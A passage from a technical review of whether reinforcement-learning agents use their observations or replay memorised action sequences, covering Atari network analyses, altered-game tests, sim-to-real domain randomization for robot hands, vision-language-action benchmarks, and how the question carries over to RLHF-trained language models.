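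An earlier paper by the same group, *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025), tested how agents that could see behaved with different partners. In its Prediction Game, four agents each choose an action and guess what the others will choose, and correct guesses earn reward. The experiment compared agents that saw their two neighbours' previous actions with blind agents that received no input, not even the clock.

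| Agent | Score with its usual partners | Score with two new partners |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted, with memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Sighted, without memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Blind, with memory | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Blind, without memory | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did nearly as well as the sighted ones because agents that train together can settle on a convention that doesn't require observations, such as always choosing the same action. The sighted agents' actions had little mutual information with their observations, which suggests that they relied on a convention too.

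The new partners followed simple repeating cycles, which an agent could in principle have worked out from its observations. Yet the agents with observations did about as badly as those without. This is stronger evidence than the mutual information alone, because it shows that having observations barely helped the agents even when using them would have been useful.

Tessera and colleagues then trained new agents alongside such partners from the beginning. The partners started each episode at a random point in their cycles, so the agents could not use a convention to predict them. The blind agents failed, but the sighted agents with memory learned to predict their partners. Their actions depended much more on their observations than in the earlier version of the game, where the same kind of network ignored its observations.

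## What is found inside trained game-playing networks

Researchers have tested whether an agent uses the screen or only counts steps by examining the inside of its trained network, or by changing the game and watching how its play changes.

### Turning a network into a finite-state machine

A recurrent network carries a memory from one step to the next. At each step it uses its memory hₜ to choose an action, reduces the screen to features fₜ, and combines the two into a new memory, hₜ₊₁ = δ(fₜ, hₜ). The memory and the features are lists of continuous numbers, which are very hard to interpret.

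*Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* describes a way to convert a recurrent policy network into a finite-state machine. The machine has a limited number of states, each labelled with an action, and a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and observation. The researchers first train two small networks, one for the memory and one for the screen features. Each compresses its input into a code whose entries are −1, 0 or 1, then reconstructs the input from the code. They insert both into the original network, so that its memory and screen features must pass through these codes. If reconstruction errors make the combined network play worse, they train it further to match the original network's action probabilities. Then they run it on the game, record which codes follow which, and use a standard algorithm to merge interchangeable states and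 observations.

They checked the method on small artificial tasks for which they knew the correct machine. In one task, called Blind, the observations carried no information about the right action, and the method correctly recovered a machine with a single observation code.

In Pong, the machine shrank from about 380 states to as few as three, one for each action, and the current screen code alone determined the next state. The Bowling machine had between 24 and 33 states and only one observation code. There was only one code even before any merging, so the network had received the same reconstructed features at every step, whatever was on the screen. It still scored 60 without further training. This is better evidence than the finished diagram that the network did not need its observations, because it was in effect playing without input from the screen. The same happened in Freeway.

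Both networks ignored the screen. The Bowling network still outscored DQN's published result, 60 to 42.4, but the Freeway network scored 21 to DQN's 30.3, so it would have scored higher by watching the traffic.

### Removing the branches

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2021), Danesh, Koul and colleagues found the smallest machines hard to interpret because merging had put screens that look nothing alike into the same state. They went back to the unmerged machines and simplified only their diagrams, for instance by replacing a long chain of states with one arrow. This left the *decision points*, the states from which the machine can go to different next states depending on the observation.

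They then tested whether those decisions mattered, with a procedure they call *functional pruning*. At each decision point, they removed one branch at a time, starting with the least used. Whenever the machine would have taken a removed branch, they made it take the most common one instead. If the score held up, they left the branch out. They did this for seven deterministic Atari games and three control tasks with some randomness, using two code sizes for each. The table gives both results where the two sizes differ.

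| Task | Decision points before | Decision points after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 5 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Boxing | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Breakout | 4, 5 | 0 | 404 | 404 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 43, 34 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,060, 3,080 |
| Pong | 0, 2 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Seaquest | 46, 18 | 0 | 2,580 | 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 102, 35 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
| CartPole | 6, 7 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
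| Acrobot | 9, 79 | 2 | −77.1 | −80.7, −79.9 |
| Lunar Lander | 195, 249 | 184, 230 | 180.4, 204.9 | 172.2, 197.3 |

Every branch in every Atari game could be removed. In Pong, the network won each point with much the same shot, and once per point it chose between nearly identical loops of actions. The choice depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, but one loop worked just as well for all rounds.

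The machines for the control tasks kept some of their decision points. In CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to balance a pole, the two that remain are easy to understand. The machine pushes left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold, then pushes right until the pole's velocity and angle trigger a switch back. The machine for Lunar Lander, in which the agent fires thrusters to land a craft, kept over 90% of its decision points.

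Danesh and colleagues call the Atari networks *pruned open-loop policies*. They compare the networks to a driver who has two equally good routes to a shop and picks one based on whether the temperature is an odd or even number. The driver reads the thermometer but gains nothing from it.

### Why every branch could go

Determinism alone would explain most of these results, so they don't prove that the networks ignored the screen. Each network always starts with the same memory and chooses its actions without chance, so it follows a single trajectory in a deterministic game, even if it uses the screen. A recording of its actions would therefore earn the same score.

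A machine built from such a game is therefore largely a record of one run. The Boxing machine with the smaller codes had 1,274 states and 1,270 observation codes. It had no decision points, even before pruning, because nearly every state had its own observation. When Danesh and colleagues merged its interchangeable states, the resulting machine had 19 states, all of them decision points. Both machines describe the same play, so the recorded game could be read as either a fixed sequence or a set of reactions.

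The simplifying steps have a similar weakness. When a machine repeated a loop several times before leaving it, the researchers counted the repetitions in a run and wrote out each one. Even if an observation caused the network to leave the loop, the count would be the same in every deterministic run, so the exit would look like part of a fixed sequence.

An appendix applies the same analysis to networks trained with R2D2, a stronger algorithm. These scored about 381,000 in Seaquest, compared with 2,580 for the original networks, and about 51,000 in Space Invaders, compared with 1,820. All their branches could also be removed, as expected if the result comes from the game rather than from how the network plays it.

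Danesh and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that a good fixed sequence of actions exists for any deterministic game, but reply that a network need not learn one, and that theirs did not, since most of their machines branched before pruning. They had expected the branches to serve some purpose, and found that they didn't. This reply is partly fair. Pruning could have failed, because sending a machine down another branch can change everything it does afterwards. It must have changed something in Ms. Pac-Man, since one score rose by 20 points. The experiment therefore shows that the recorded choices between branches earned no extra reward, but not what the network would do if the screen changed.

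The control tasks don't settle the matter either. They kept their branches, but they also had randomness, which made observations necessary. CartPole with a single fixed start would be a useful comparison. By the argument above, a fixed sequence of actions would then match any deterministic CartPole policy, including one that relies heavily on observations of the pole.

This objection doesn't apply to the Bowling result from the earlier paper, because there the network itself kept playing without information from the screen. But the result doesn't hold for every network that plays Bowling. Danesh and colleagues trained theirs with the same algorithm, A3C, and it also scored 60. With codes of the same size, their machine used 552 observation codes, while the earlier one used one.

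They also tried Atari games with randomness. Different episodes shared some states, but most states appeared in only one episode, and the machines were too complex to analyse. The method may be inadequate, or the networks may store large numbers of fixed action patterns and respond to a new situation with the pattern for the most similar stored one. That would be a form of lookup, like the "soft" lookup tables that Zhang and colleagues described in their mazes. A less interesting explanation is that any network whose memory records the screen in detail will enter new states whenever the screen is new, whether it plays by lookup or by a better method.

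### Changing the game under a trained agent

A more direct test for blindness is to change what the agent sees, ideally without changing what the buttons do. A blind agent would then press the same buttons and get the same score, so a large drop in score proves that the agent was using what it saw.

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an adjustable copy of Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The player earns reward the first time it crosses each line segment of a grid, and the episode ends if one of five enemies touches it. The player always starts in the same place and the enemies follow a timetable, so a fixed sequence of moves would be enough to play well. Witty and colleagues trained an improved version of DQN on this game, then filled in one segment before play began, as if the player had already crossed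 it. The agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude.

When Witty and colleagues filled in between one and four segments, the trained agent mostly stood still, and the episode often ended before it had crossed a single segment. A blind agent would have followed its usual route past the usual enemies and lost little more than the reward for the filled segments, so the trained agent was clearly using the screen, and the change disrupted its play. The agent did about as badly when they moved the player's starting position, but a blind agent would probably have failed there too.

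The researchers trained a new agent on each altered game to check that the changes hadn't simply made it harder. These agents earned 77% of the normal reward with segments filled in and 90% with the moved starts, so both versions were playable. With one to four enemies removed, the new agent earned only 14%. This is odd because fewer enemies should make the game easier, and it makes the original agent's results on that version hard to interpret.

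The network did worst in the altered games where its internal activity was furthest from anything in its training data. It also consistently overestimated how much reward it would get from unfamiliar states. Both findings fit an agent that has learned what to do only along a narrow route. Starting every training episode with 50 random actions widened that route. An agent trained this way earned almost twice as much reward as the original agent in the altered games, and did better in every condition. Training for longer, until the reward stopped rising, made performance in the altered games slightly worse.

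### Recoloured and simplified Atari games

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, did the same for many real Atari games by overwriting the emulated console's memory during play. Most of their changes were meant to keep the game's difficulty the same or reduce it. They tested agents trained with several algorithms on 200 million frames. They used sticky actions in both training and testing, so the agents were unlikely to have earned their scores by blindly replaying precisely timed sequences. About 130 people also played, after 10 to 15 minutes of practice. Each cell gives the score in the original game, then in the altered one. IMPALA is an algorithm that trains on experience from many copies of a game at once.

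| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
| Pong, opponent stands still after its shot | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Kangaroo, enemies removed | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |

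The colour changes are the clearest evidence that the agents do not ignore the screen, because only the appearance of the game changed. An agent that ignored the screen would have scored 391 in Breakout whatever the colour of the ball. In a recoloured River Raid, DQN's score fell from 14,030 to 439, below the 1,476 earned by random button presses, so the unfamiliar colours misled the agent.

When the cars in Freeway were stopped, people scored twice as much as usual, but DQN scored zero. The chicken can move only up and down the screen, so its path must have been clear for people to score that well. An agent that always pressed Up would have crossed repeatedly. Unlike the network that only ever presses Up, DQN had therefore learned something that depended on moving traffic. A network can play Freeway respectably while either ignoring the cars or relying on them too much.

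Pong is the best-understood case of reliance on the wrong feature. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good indicator of the ball's height. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that agents use the paddle for this purpose. In the altered game, the opponent stays still while the ball travels towards the agent, so its paddle no longer indicates the ball's height. Maps of which pixels influence the network had not revealed the problem, because they highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for an agent that plays properly.

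In Kangaroo, by contrast, the agents seem to have failed because they didn't learn the intended goal. The player is supposed to climb to her joey, and can also score by punching monkeys on the way. Blüml and colleagues note that agents put fighting ahead of the rescue. Once the monkeys were gone, the agents had lost their source of points and didn't look for another. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about whether they could see.

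Blüml and colleagues conclude from these drops in performance that agents consistently rely on shortcuts, but "shortcut" covers at least two things here. The Pong agents used a feature that merely correlates with the one that matters, while the Breakout agents may have been tracking the ball but failed to recognise it in red. Agents that received object positions instead of raw pixels coped much better with new colours. One scored 94 in ordinary Boxing and 80 with the player recoloured, and another scored 96 in both. Agents given object positions still failed at many changes to the gameplay.

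The comparison with people also makes people look slightly better than they were. Their scores in the altered Pong held steady partly because they had been losing badly to begin with, and their average of −12.2 is not far above PPO's −15. The human results are more convincing in games such as Freeway and Kangaroo, where people noticed that the game had become easier and took advantage of it. Agents sometimes took advantage of easier games too. When Blüml and colleagues froze the flying enemies in the shooting game Star Gunner, DQN's score rose from about 59,000 to 235,000.

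### Reading the clock on the screen

Some agents fall between ignoring their observations and using them normally. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Sonic the Hedgehog, using the same 47 training levels and 11 test levels as Nichol and colleagues. Maps of influential pixels highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner, as well as background objects such as clouds. Song and colleagues then trained an agent that could see only the scoreboard and timer, and it still reached the training target of 5,000 points.

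That agent received an observation at every step, but the observation showed none of the platforms or enemies ahead. A timer on the screen lets even a network without memory follow a fixed schedule of actions, as the StarCraft agents that received only the time step could. The agent's success shows that the scoreboard was enough for the training levels. To test whether ordinary agents also relied on the scoreboard, Song and colleagues covered it with a black rectangle during training. Average reward on the test levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with scores typically varying by about 40 between runs. The scoreboard therefore caused some of the difficulty with new levels, but most of it must have come from elsewhere.

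They use the term *observational overfitting* for an agent's reliance on parts of its observations that have nothing to do with how the game works, and a small linear model shows why reward doesn't prevent it. Suppose the best action in state s is Ps, where P is a matrix. The agent doesn't see s directly. It sees two scrambled copies of it, Cs and Gs. The matrix C is the same on every level, like the look of Sonic himself, while G differs from level to level, like the scenery. Both preserve all the information in s, so that CᵀC and GᵀG are the identity matrix. Now consider a policy that takes a share α of its action from the first copy and the rest from the second:

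a = α P Cᵀ(Cs) + (1 − α) P Gᵀ(Gs) = α Ps + (1 − α) Ps = Ps.

On this level, the action is perfect for every value of α. On a new level, with a different matrix in place of G, the second term is wrong, so only a policy with α = 1 still acts perfectly. Training on one level does not favor that policy over the others. Song and colleagues prove that, in a one-step version of the problem, ordinary gradient descent from a random start can't remove the part of the policy that reads G. In their simulations, the loss on new levels grew roughly with the square root of the size of the irrelevant copy.

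Song and colleagues also tested how well image-processing networks could memorise when shown only the level-specific copy. The smallest, with about 600,000 parameters, could learn 30 levels of a simple control task but not 50. A slightly larger one could learn 2 but not 5, and the largest, with 823,000 parameters, could not learn even 2. The ranking was reversed for generalisation, both in a related set of tasks and in CoinRun, where the largest network did best on new levels. A larger network therefore does not necessarily memorise better, and the researchers suspect that the extra layers in the larger networks steer training towards simpler policies.

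## Transfer from simulators to real robots

Unlike an Atari emulator, a real robot never produces exactly the same result twice from the same actions, because its joints wear, its sensors drift, and friction varies between surfaces. Running a simulator-trained policy on a robot, known as *sim-to-real transfer*, therefore tests how much the policy depends on the exact behavior of its simulator.

A policy trained in a simulator can fail on a real robot because it memorised a sequence of actions and can't recover when the robot deviates from it. A policy that responds to every observation can also fail, if its responses suit the simulator's physics but not the robot's. The robot drops objects in both cases, so the failure alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

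### What a simulator gets wrong

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes how a five-fingered robot hand at OpenAI differed from its simulation. The real hand moves its joints by pulling on tendons, but the simulator turned each joint directly and treated every surface as rigid. The hand's touch sensors measure the pressure of a fluid inside each fingertip, which also depends on air pressure and temperature, so the researchers didn't give the policy those readings. Objects sometimes caught on a screw hole that the simulated hand didn't have. The robot also broke often, and repairs tended to change how it behaved.

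A robot and its simulator can move differently even when they receive identical commands. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) compared the two while the hand moved freely in the air, and the real and simulated joints took visibly different paths. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) reports the same result for a seven-jointed arm. A sequence of commands recorded in simulation therefore goes wrong on the real robot before the robot has touched anything. A repetitive gait can tolerate such errors, as the open-loop quadruped's did, but a finger that has to meet the edge of a block can tolerate less error.

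Observations let a policy correct some of these errors, but the policy has also learned how strongly the world responds to each command. A policy that has only pushed a puck across a rough table will push too hard on a smooth one, no matter how well it sees the puck. Peng and colleagues add that learning algorithms tend to exploit a simulator's quirks, which leads them to movements that no real robot can make.

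### Training on many simulators at once

*Domain randomization* means training a policy in a simulator whose appearance or physics varies at random. Let μ be a list of settings, such as friction and mass, and let ρ be the distribution from which the simulator draws them. Peng and colleagues' objective is to maximise

E_μ∼ρ [ E_τ∼p(τ|π,μ) [ Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] ],

where τ is a trajectory that policy π produces in the simulator with settings μ. The policy should earn the highest average return over all the simulators, counting each in proportion to how often it comes up.

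Ordinary training uses a single μ. Varying μ gives the policy a reason to use its observations, even if each simulator is deterministic.

The idea dates back to at least 1997. According to *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017), Jakobi proposed slightly varying every part of a simulator that has a basis in reality and completely randomising every part that doesn't. A controller then gains nothing by relying on a feature that exists only in the simulator.

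If friction varies between episodes but stays constant within each one, a policy can infer it from its first few movements and adjust. In principle, the policy could then ignore its observations and replay an action sequence suited to that friction. Random delays and small pushes at every step prevent this, much as sticky actions do in Atari, because they keep knocking the robot off its planned path. Sensor noise makes each reading less reliable without disturbing the robot's path. It discourages the policy from depending on exact values, and it can teach the policy to ignore a sensor altogether, as Raffin and colleagues concluded about SAC.

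Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate an object on a table from one camera image. The training pictures were crude simulations with random colours, patterns, lighting and camera positions. On real photographs the network was off by about 1.5 centimetres on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres in simulation. Accuracy fell considerably when training used fewer than 1,000 random texture schemes. Leaving other objects out of the training pictures raised the error on cluttered real tables from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres.

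A robot arm using the network's estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. This is good evidence that varied pictures help perception transfer, but weak evidence about control. The network learned from labelled pictures, without reinforcement learning, and standard planning software worked out the grasp from the network's position estimate. The arm then followed a fixed plan based on that single estimate, which is enough when the object stays still.

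### Pushing a puck

Peng and colleagues randomised the physics of a simulator in which a robot arm had to push a puck to within 7 centimetres of a target. The puck and the target were placed at random in a 30-centimetre square. The researchers varied 95 settings. The mass of each part of the arm ranged from a quarter to four times its default, and the damping in each joint from a fifth to 20 times its default. Most settings stayed fixed for an episode, but the sensor noise and the time between actions changed at every step. The researchers then ran the policies on a real arm without further training.

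| Policy | Success in randomised simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised training, with memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Randomised training, sees the last eight steps | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomised training, no memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No randomization, no memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The fair comparison for the policy trained without randomization is the other policy without memory, so randomization raised success from 0% to 67%.

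The policy trained without randomization never succeeded on the real arm because its responses didn't suit the arm, the puck or the table, not because it was replaying actions blindly. In simulation, it succeeded in 51% of episodes with unfamiliar physics. Even a policy that always left the puck in the middle of the square would be close enough to only about 17% of random targets, so the trained policy was evidently using the positions of the puck and the target.

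Peng and colleagues also retrained the policy that had memory, holding a different simulator setting constant each time. Its success on the real arm fell to 64% with fixed masses for the arm's parts and to 48% with fixed puck friction. Removing variation that occurred at every step lowered it much further, to 29% with a constant time between actions and 25% without sensor noise. The varied timing had added an average of only 1 to 8 milliseconds to the usual 40, so a policy can depend closely on timing even when it uses its observations. Each figure comes from 12 to 28 trials, which is enough to trust the large drops but not the order of the small ones.

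The policy with memory also coped with a change that the researchers had not simulated. When they stuck a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, which reduced its friction, the arm still succeeded 91% of the time.

### Turning a block in a robot hand

Andrychowicz and colleagues gave the OpenAI hand a harder task. The hand had to turn a block to one random orientation after another until it dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target, or completed 50 turns. About 12 times a second, the policy received the positions of the fingertips and the block, and the rotation still needed.

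The simulator varied sizes, masses, friction, joint damping, motor strength and gravity between episodes. The researchers also added effects the simulator lacked, including slack in the motors, delayed actions, lost tracking markers and small random forces. They trained five policies, leaving out different groups of these variations, and alternated between them on the same robot for ten trials each.

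| Training simulator | Median turns on the real hand | Mean turns |
|---|---|---|
| All variations | 13 | 18.8 |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| No variation in physics | 2 | 3.5 |
| No added effects | 2 | 3.5 |
| No variations at all | 0 | 1.1 |

Individual trials of the best policy ranged from 1 turn to 50, so the gap between the medians of 13 and 8.5 may be chance. The gap between 13 and 0 is much less likely to be. Training with sensor noise made more difference when the block was located with cameras, which are less accurate than motion tracking. The median was 11.5 turns with noise and 3.5 without.

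Because each target was random, no fixed sequence of actions could have solved this task, even in the unvaried simulator. The policy trained there turned the simulated block well, so it must have used its observations. Memorisation might still have contributed to its failure on the real hand, if it had learned what to do only in the narrow range of states that one set of physics produces. The experiment can't distinguish between this explanation and the possibility that the policy responded wrongly to familiar states.

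Randomization didn't fully close the gap. The best policy achieved a median of 50 turns in simulation, the maximum per trial. After further training on an eight-sided prism, a policy achieved a median of 5 turns on the real hand. With a sphere, the hand managed only a few turns, perhaps because the researchers hadn't varied settings that affect rolling.

### Inferring the physics from recent observations

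Unlike a replayed action sequence, a policy with memory can adjust to a heavier puck or a slower motor by comparing what it commanded with what happened next. At each step, Peng and colleagues' network received the current state and its own previous action, and it summarized the past in an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. If a firm push barely moves the puck, the puck is heavy or the table is rough, and the next push should be harder. The network learned to make this adjustment from reward, without anyone specifying which physical quantities to estimate.

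There is direct evidence that the OpenAI hand's policy did something similar. After the policy had handled a simulated block for five seconds, the network's memory was enough to predict whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases. On the real hand, the policy with memory had a median of 13 turns, compared with 3.5 for one without, which often got stuck until time ran out. The two measurements were made on different dates, so changes in the robot may account for part of the difference. In a simulator without randomization, where there was nothing hidden to work out, memory gave no advantage, and the two types of network learned equally quickly and reached the same performance.

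Memory can have the opposite effect in *imitation learning*, where a network learns to predict the actions in recorded demonstrations. People's actions change slowly, so the network can often predict the next action well by copying the previous one. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees the light learns to brake when it is on, so when the network drives, nothing prompts it to start braking. A reinforcement learner is less likely to make this mistake because it acts for itself during training and loses reward when it fails to brake.

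### Caution and the choice of ranges

Training across many simulators can make a policy cautious. Suppose a robot makes ten pushes on a table that is equally likely to be slippery or sticky, and the two look the same. A soft push earns 1 point on the slippery table and nothing on the sticky one, and a hard push does the reverse. A slow nudge earns 0.7 points on either.

| Policy | Slippery table | Sticky table | Average |
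|---|---|---|---|
| Always push hard | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Always nudge | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Push hard, and switch to soft if the first push fails | 9 | 10 | 9.5 |

A policy that keeps no record of earlier pushes does best by nudging, which is safe on both tables but isn't the best action on either. No fixed sequence of actions does better than nudging. A policy with memory loses at most one push. The hidden friction plays the same role as the hidden rules in Ghosh and colleagues' epistemic POMDP.

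Chen, Hu and colleagues (2022) give a general theory in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*. They define the *sim-to-real gap* as the difference in score, on the real system, between the best policy for that system and the policy that domain randomization produces. They prove that, under certain conditions, transfer can succeed without any real-world training, and they stress the importance of memory. In the table example, memory keeps the gap to at most 1 point, even over a thousand pushes, while the gap for the policy that always nudges grows by 0.3 points with every push.

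Their analysis assumes that the real system matches one of the simulators and that the robot can recover from its mistakes. Neither assumption quite holds for the OpenAI hand, because no simulator setting reproduced the screw hole and a dropped block ended the trial.

The assumption about matching simulators makes the choice of randomization ranges important. Ranges that are too narrow leave out the real robot, while ranges that are too wide make the policy overcautious or prevent it from learning the task. Wide ranges also lengthen training. Andrychowicz and colleagues needed about 3 years of simulated experience (1.5 hours of real time) to learn block-turning without randomization, and about 100 years (50 hours of real time) to reach the same performance with it.

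### Widening the ranges automatically

For the block-turning hand, OpenAI's researchers tuned the ranges manually, going back and forth between simulator and robot. Akkaya and colleagues replaced most of this work with *automatic domain randomization*, which makes the simulator more varied as the policy improves:

1. Start with a single simulator, in which the lower and upper limits of every setting equal the value measured on the robot.
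2. In most episodes, draw each setting at random between its limits and train the policy as usual.
3. In the remaining episodes, pick one setting, place it exactly at its lower or upper limit, draw the others at random, and record how many times the policy succeeds.
4. Once enough results have accumulated for that limit, average them. If the average is above a high threshold, move the limit outwards by a fixed amount. If it is below a low threshold, move the limit inwards.
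5. Repeat until training ends.

Each limit moves separately, so the policy can meet much higher friction than the robot's while the lower limit stays where it is. Akkaya and colleagues measure the overall spread as

(1/d) Σ log(upper limit − lower limit),

summed over the d settings. A higher number means a more varied simulator.

They used this method to train the same hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. An ordinary solver program chose which faces to turn, so the policy only had to carry out the turns without dropping the cube. The plan for the cube was a fixed list of moves, while the fingers needed constant feedback. Training took several months and used about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The real hand solved about 20% of the hardest scrambles and 60% of easier ones.

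Akkaya and colleagues suggest that when simulators vary enough, a network of limited size can't store a separate solution for each one, so it has to learn to adapt. This is plausible because many settings vary over continuous ranges, so there is no short list of simulators to recognise. It also depends on which settings people choose to vary, because the method widens existing ranges but can't add an effect that the simulator lacks.

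Robotics researchers still use the method. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) applies it to a simulated hand that turns a large cube. The ranges of sensor noise, action delays and physical properties widen over 2 billion frames of training. The paper then compares the finished policies at the same level of randomization, since better policies would otherwise be tested in harder simulators. Its best method averaged 12.3 successful turns in a row.

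### Robot models trained on demonstrations

Many recent robot policies are *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Most are imitation learners, so their failures aren't direct evidence about reinforcement learning. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual benchmark, LIBERO, tests these models on their training tasks with almost imperceptible shifts in the objects' positions.

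When Zhou and colleagues moved the objects further or changed the task, some models fell from above 90% success to zero. One model grasped at the place where a missing bottle usually stood, and made nearly the same movement when its instruction was gibberish. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the camera angle or the arm's starting pose, and success fell from 95% to below 30% in some cases. The simulator's physics stayed the same, so inaccurate physics can't explain these failures.

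Success dropped nearly to zero when Fei and colleagues blacked out all the cameras, so the models aren't blindly replaying movements. They seem to recognise a scene and then follow a familiar route, and they rely less on the instruction. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without an instruction as with one. But Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, found that blank instructions cut success from 94% to 25% for the model π0 and from 95% to 50% for its successor, π0.5. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, attribute the weaker reliance on instructions to the data. Each demonstration contains many images but only one instruction, so a model can often predict the movement from the images alone.

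Reinforcement fine-tuning on the same scenes doesn't seem to help. RIPT-VLA, which adds it to OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded 36.7% of the time from new starting poses, compared with 37.2% for OpenVLA-OFT alone, and 58.3% of the time with new camera angles, compared with 59.7%. This is unsurprising, since the training scenes hardly varied.

### Reasoning models that operate robots

Reinforcement learning produced a more flexible policy when it started from a general reasoning model. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (November 2026), Tang, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model that takes text and images. In each round, the model receives camera images and the arm's position, reasons in writing, and specifies how far the gripper should move and turn. Ordinary control software carries out the move and stops the arm before the model receives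 the result. Earlier rounds stay in the model's context, so it has access to the whole episode.

The model trained without demonstrations. It made eight attempts from each starting state and earned 1 point for each one that completed the task and nothing otherwise. Training made the responses in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. The model could not learn from a task if every attempt failed, so Tang and colleagues began with tasks that it sometimes completed and added harder ones later. Its success rate on LIBERO rose from 1.6% to 74.4%, close to the 80.6% that GPT-6 Astra achieved at its highest reasoning effort.

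They then tested the LIBERO-trained model on the changes LIBERO-PRO introduces and compared its results with published ones for π0.5, which had learned from demonstrations of every LIBERO task.

| Test | π0.5 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO tasks | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| Different task in a familiar scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |
| Objects swapped | 20.8% | 57.5% |
| Instruction reworded | 95.8% | 73.3% |
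| Objects restyled | 96.0% | 60.2% |

π0.5 did better wherever the demonstrated movement was still correct. When the instruction asked for something else, it tended to carry out the task it had learned in that scene. The reasoning model usually lost some accuracy but kept following the instruction, and it coped much better when the objects had changed places. It therefore wasn't just replaying a movement that it associated with the scene.

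The comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning prevents memorisation, because the two models also differ in their earlier training and only one reasons before it moves. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model could already interpret a scene and an instruction, and that reinforcement learning taught it to act on them. Training the same model on demonstrations would test this, but they chose not to.

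After further training on two tasks in another simulator, the model was tested on a real two-armed robot that it had never controlled. It had to pick up ten different objects, twice each, and use a set square to push three blocks into line in ten more trials. It succeeded in 18 of the 30 trials, compared with 7 for the version trained only on LIBERO and none for the original model. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 42% to 75%.

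The training setup that Tang and colleagues describe doesn't include domain randomization. The way the model controls the arm probably makes randomization less necessary. The model never chooses motor forces, and because the arm comes to rest before the next observation, small differences in friction or delay have little time to build up. If the gripper stops a centimetre short, the next observation shows the error and the model can correct it. The OpenAI hand had no such pauses, because a block can slip from its fingers in a fraction of a second.

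Reasoning makes the model slow. Even on very fast hardware, it takes about 4 seconds to reason before an average move, and its successful trials on the real robot took between 7 and 24 rounds. When Tang and colleagues had it reason less, its success rate on LIBERO fell from 74.4% to 21.9%. The model also remained sensitive to the arm's starting pose. Changing that pose lowered its success rate by 36.5 percentage points, the largest drop from any change in LIBERO-Plus.

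## How far the problem carries over to language models trained with human feedback

When a language model answers one prompt at a time, its environment is as deterministic as an Atari emulator, but its episodes start from thousands of different prompts. This variety removes most of the incentive to ignore the observation, though the model can still neglect it in milder ways.

### A deterministic environment with many starts

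Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *From r to Q* (2024) describes RLHF as a task in which each token is an action. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the next state is

f(s, a) = s | a,

where the bar means that token a joins the end of text s. No chance is involved, so only the start varies, with each episode beginning from a prompt drawn from a distribution.

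| | Bowling on an emulator | Single-turn RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The same every time | One of many prompts |
| Action | A button press | A token |
| Effect of an action | Fixed by the emulator | The token joins the text |
| Later observations | A new screen at every step | None from outside the model |
| Reward | Points during the game | One score for the whole answer |

Because the reward model scores only the finished answer, researchers often treat the whole answer as one action. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) call this a contextual bandit, a task in which an agent sees some context, makes one choice and receives one reward. On this view, the model assembles its choice by writing tokens and doesn't navigate an environment. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the main appeal of this approach is that there are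 no dynamics to explore. The approach doesn't fit agents that call tools over many turns, since they receive new observations between calls.

The model usually samples each token from its own probabilities. Its answers therefore vary, but the randomness comes from the policy, not the environment, so the model has no extra need to consult the prompt. It does have a reason to read its own text, because if it samples a poor token at the start of a calculation, it has to continue from there. Random actions had a similar effect on game-playing agents by taking them off their usual routes.

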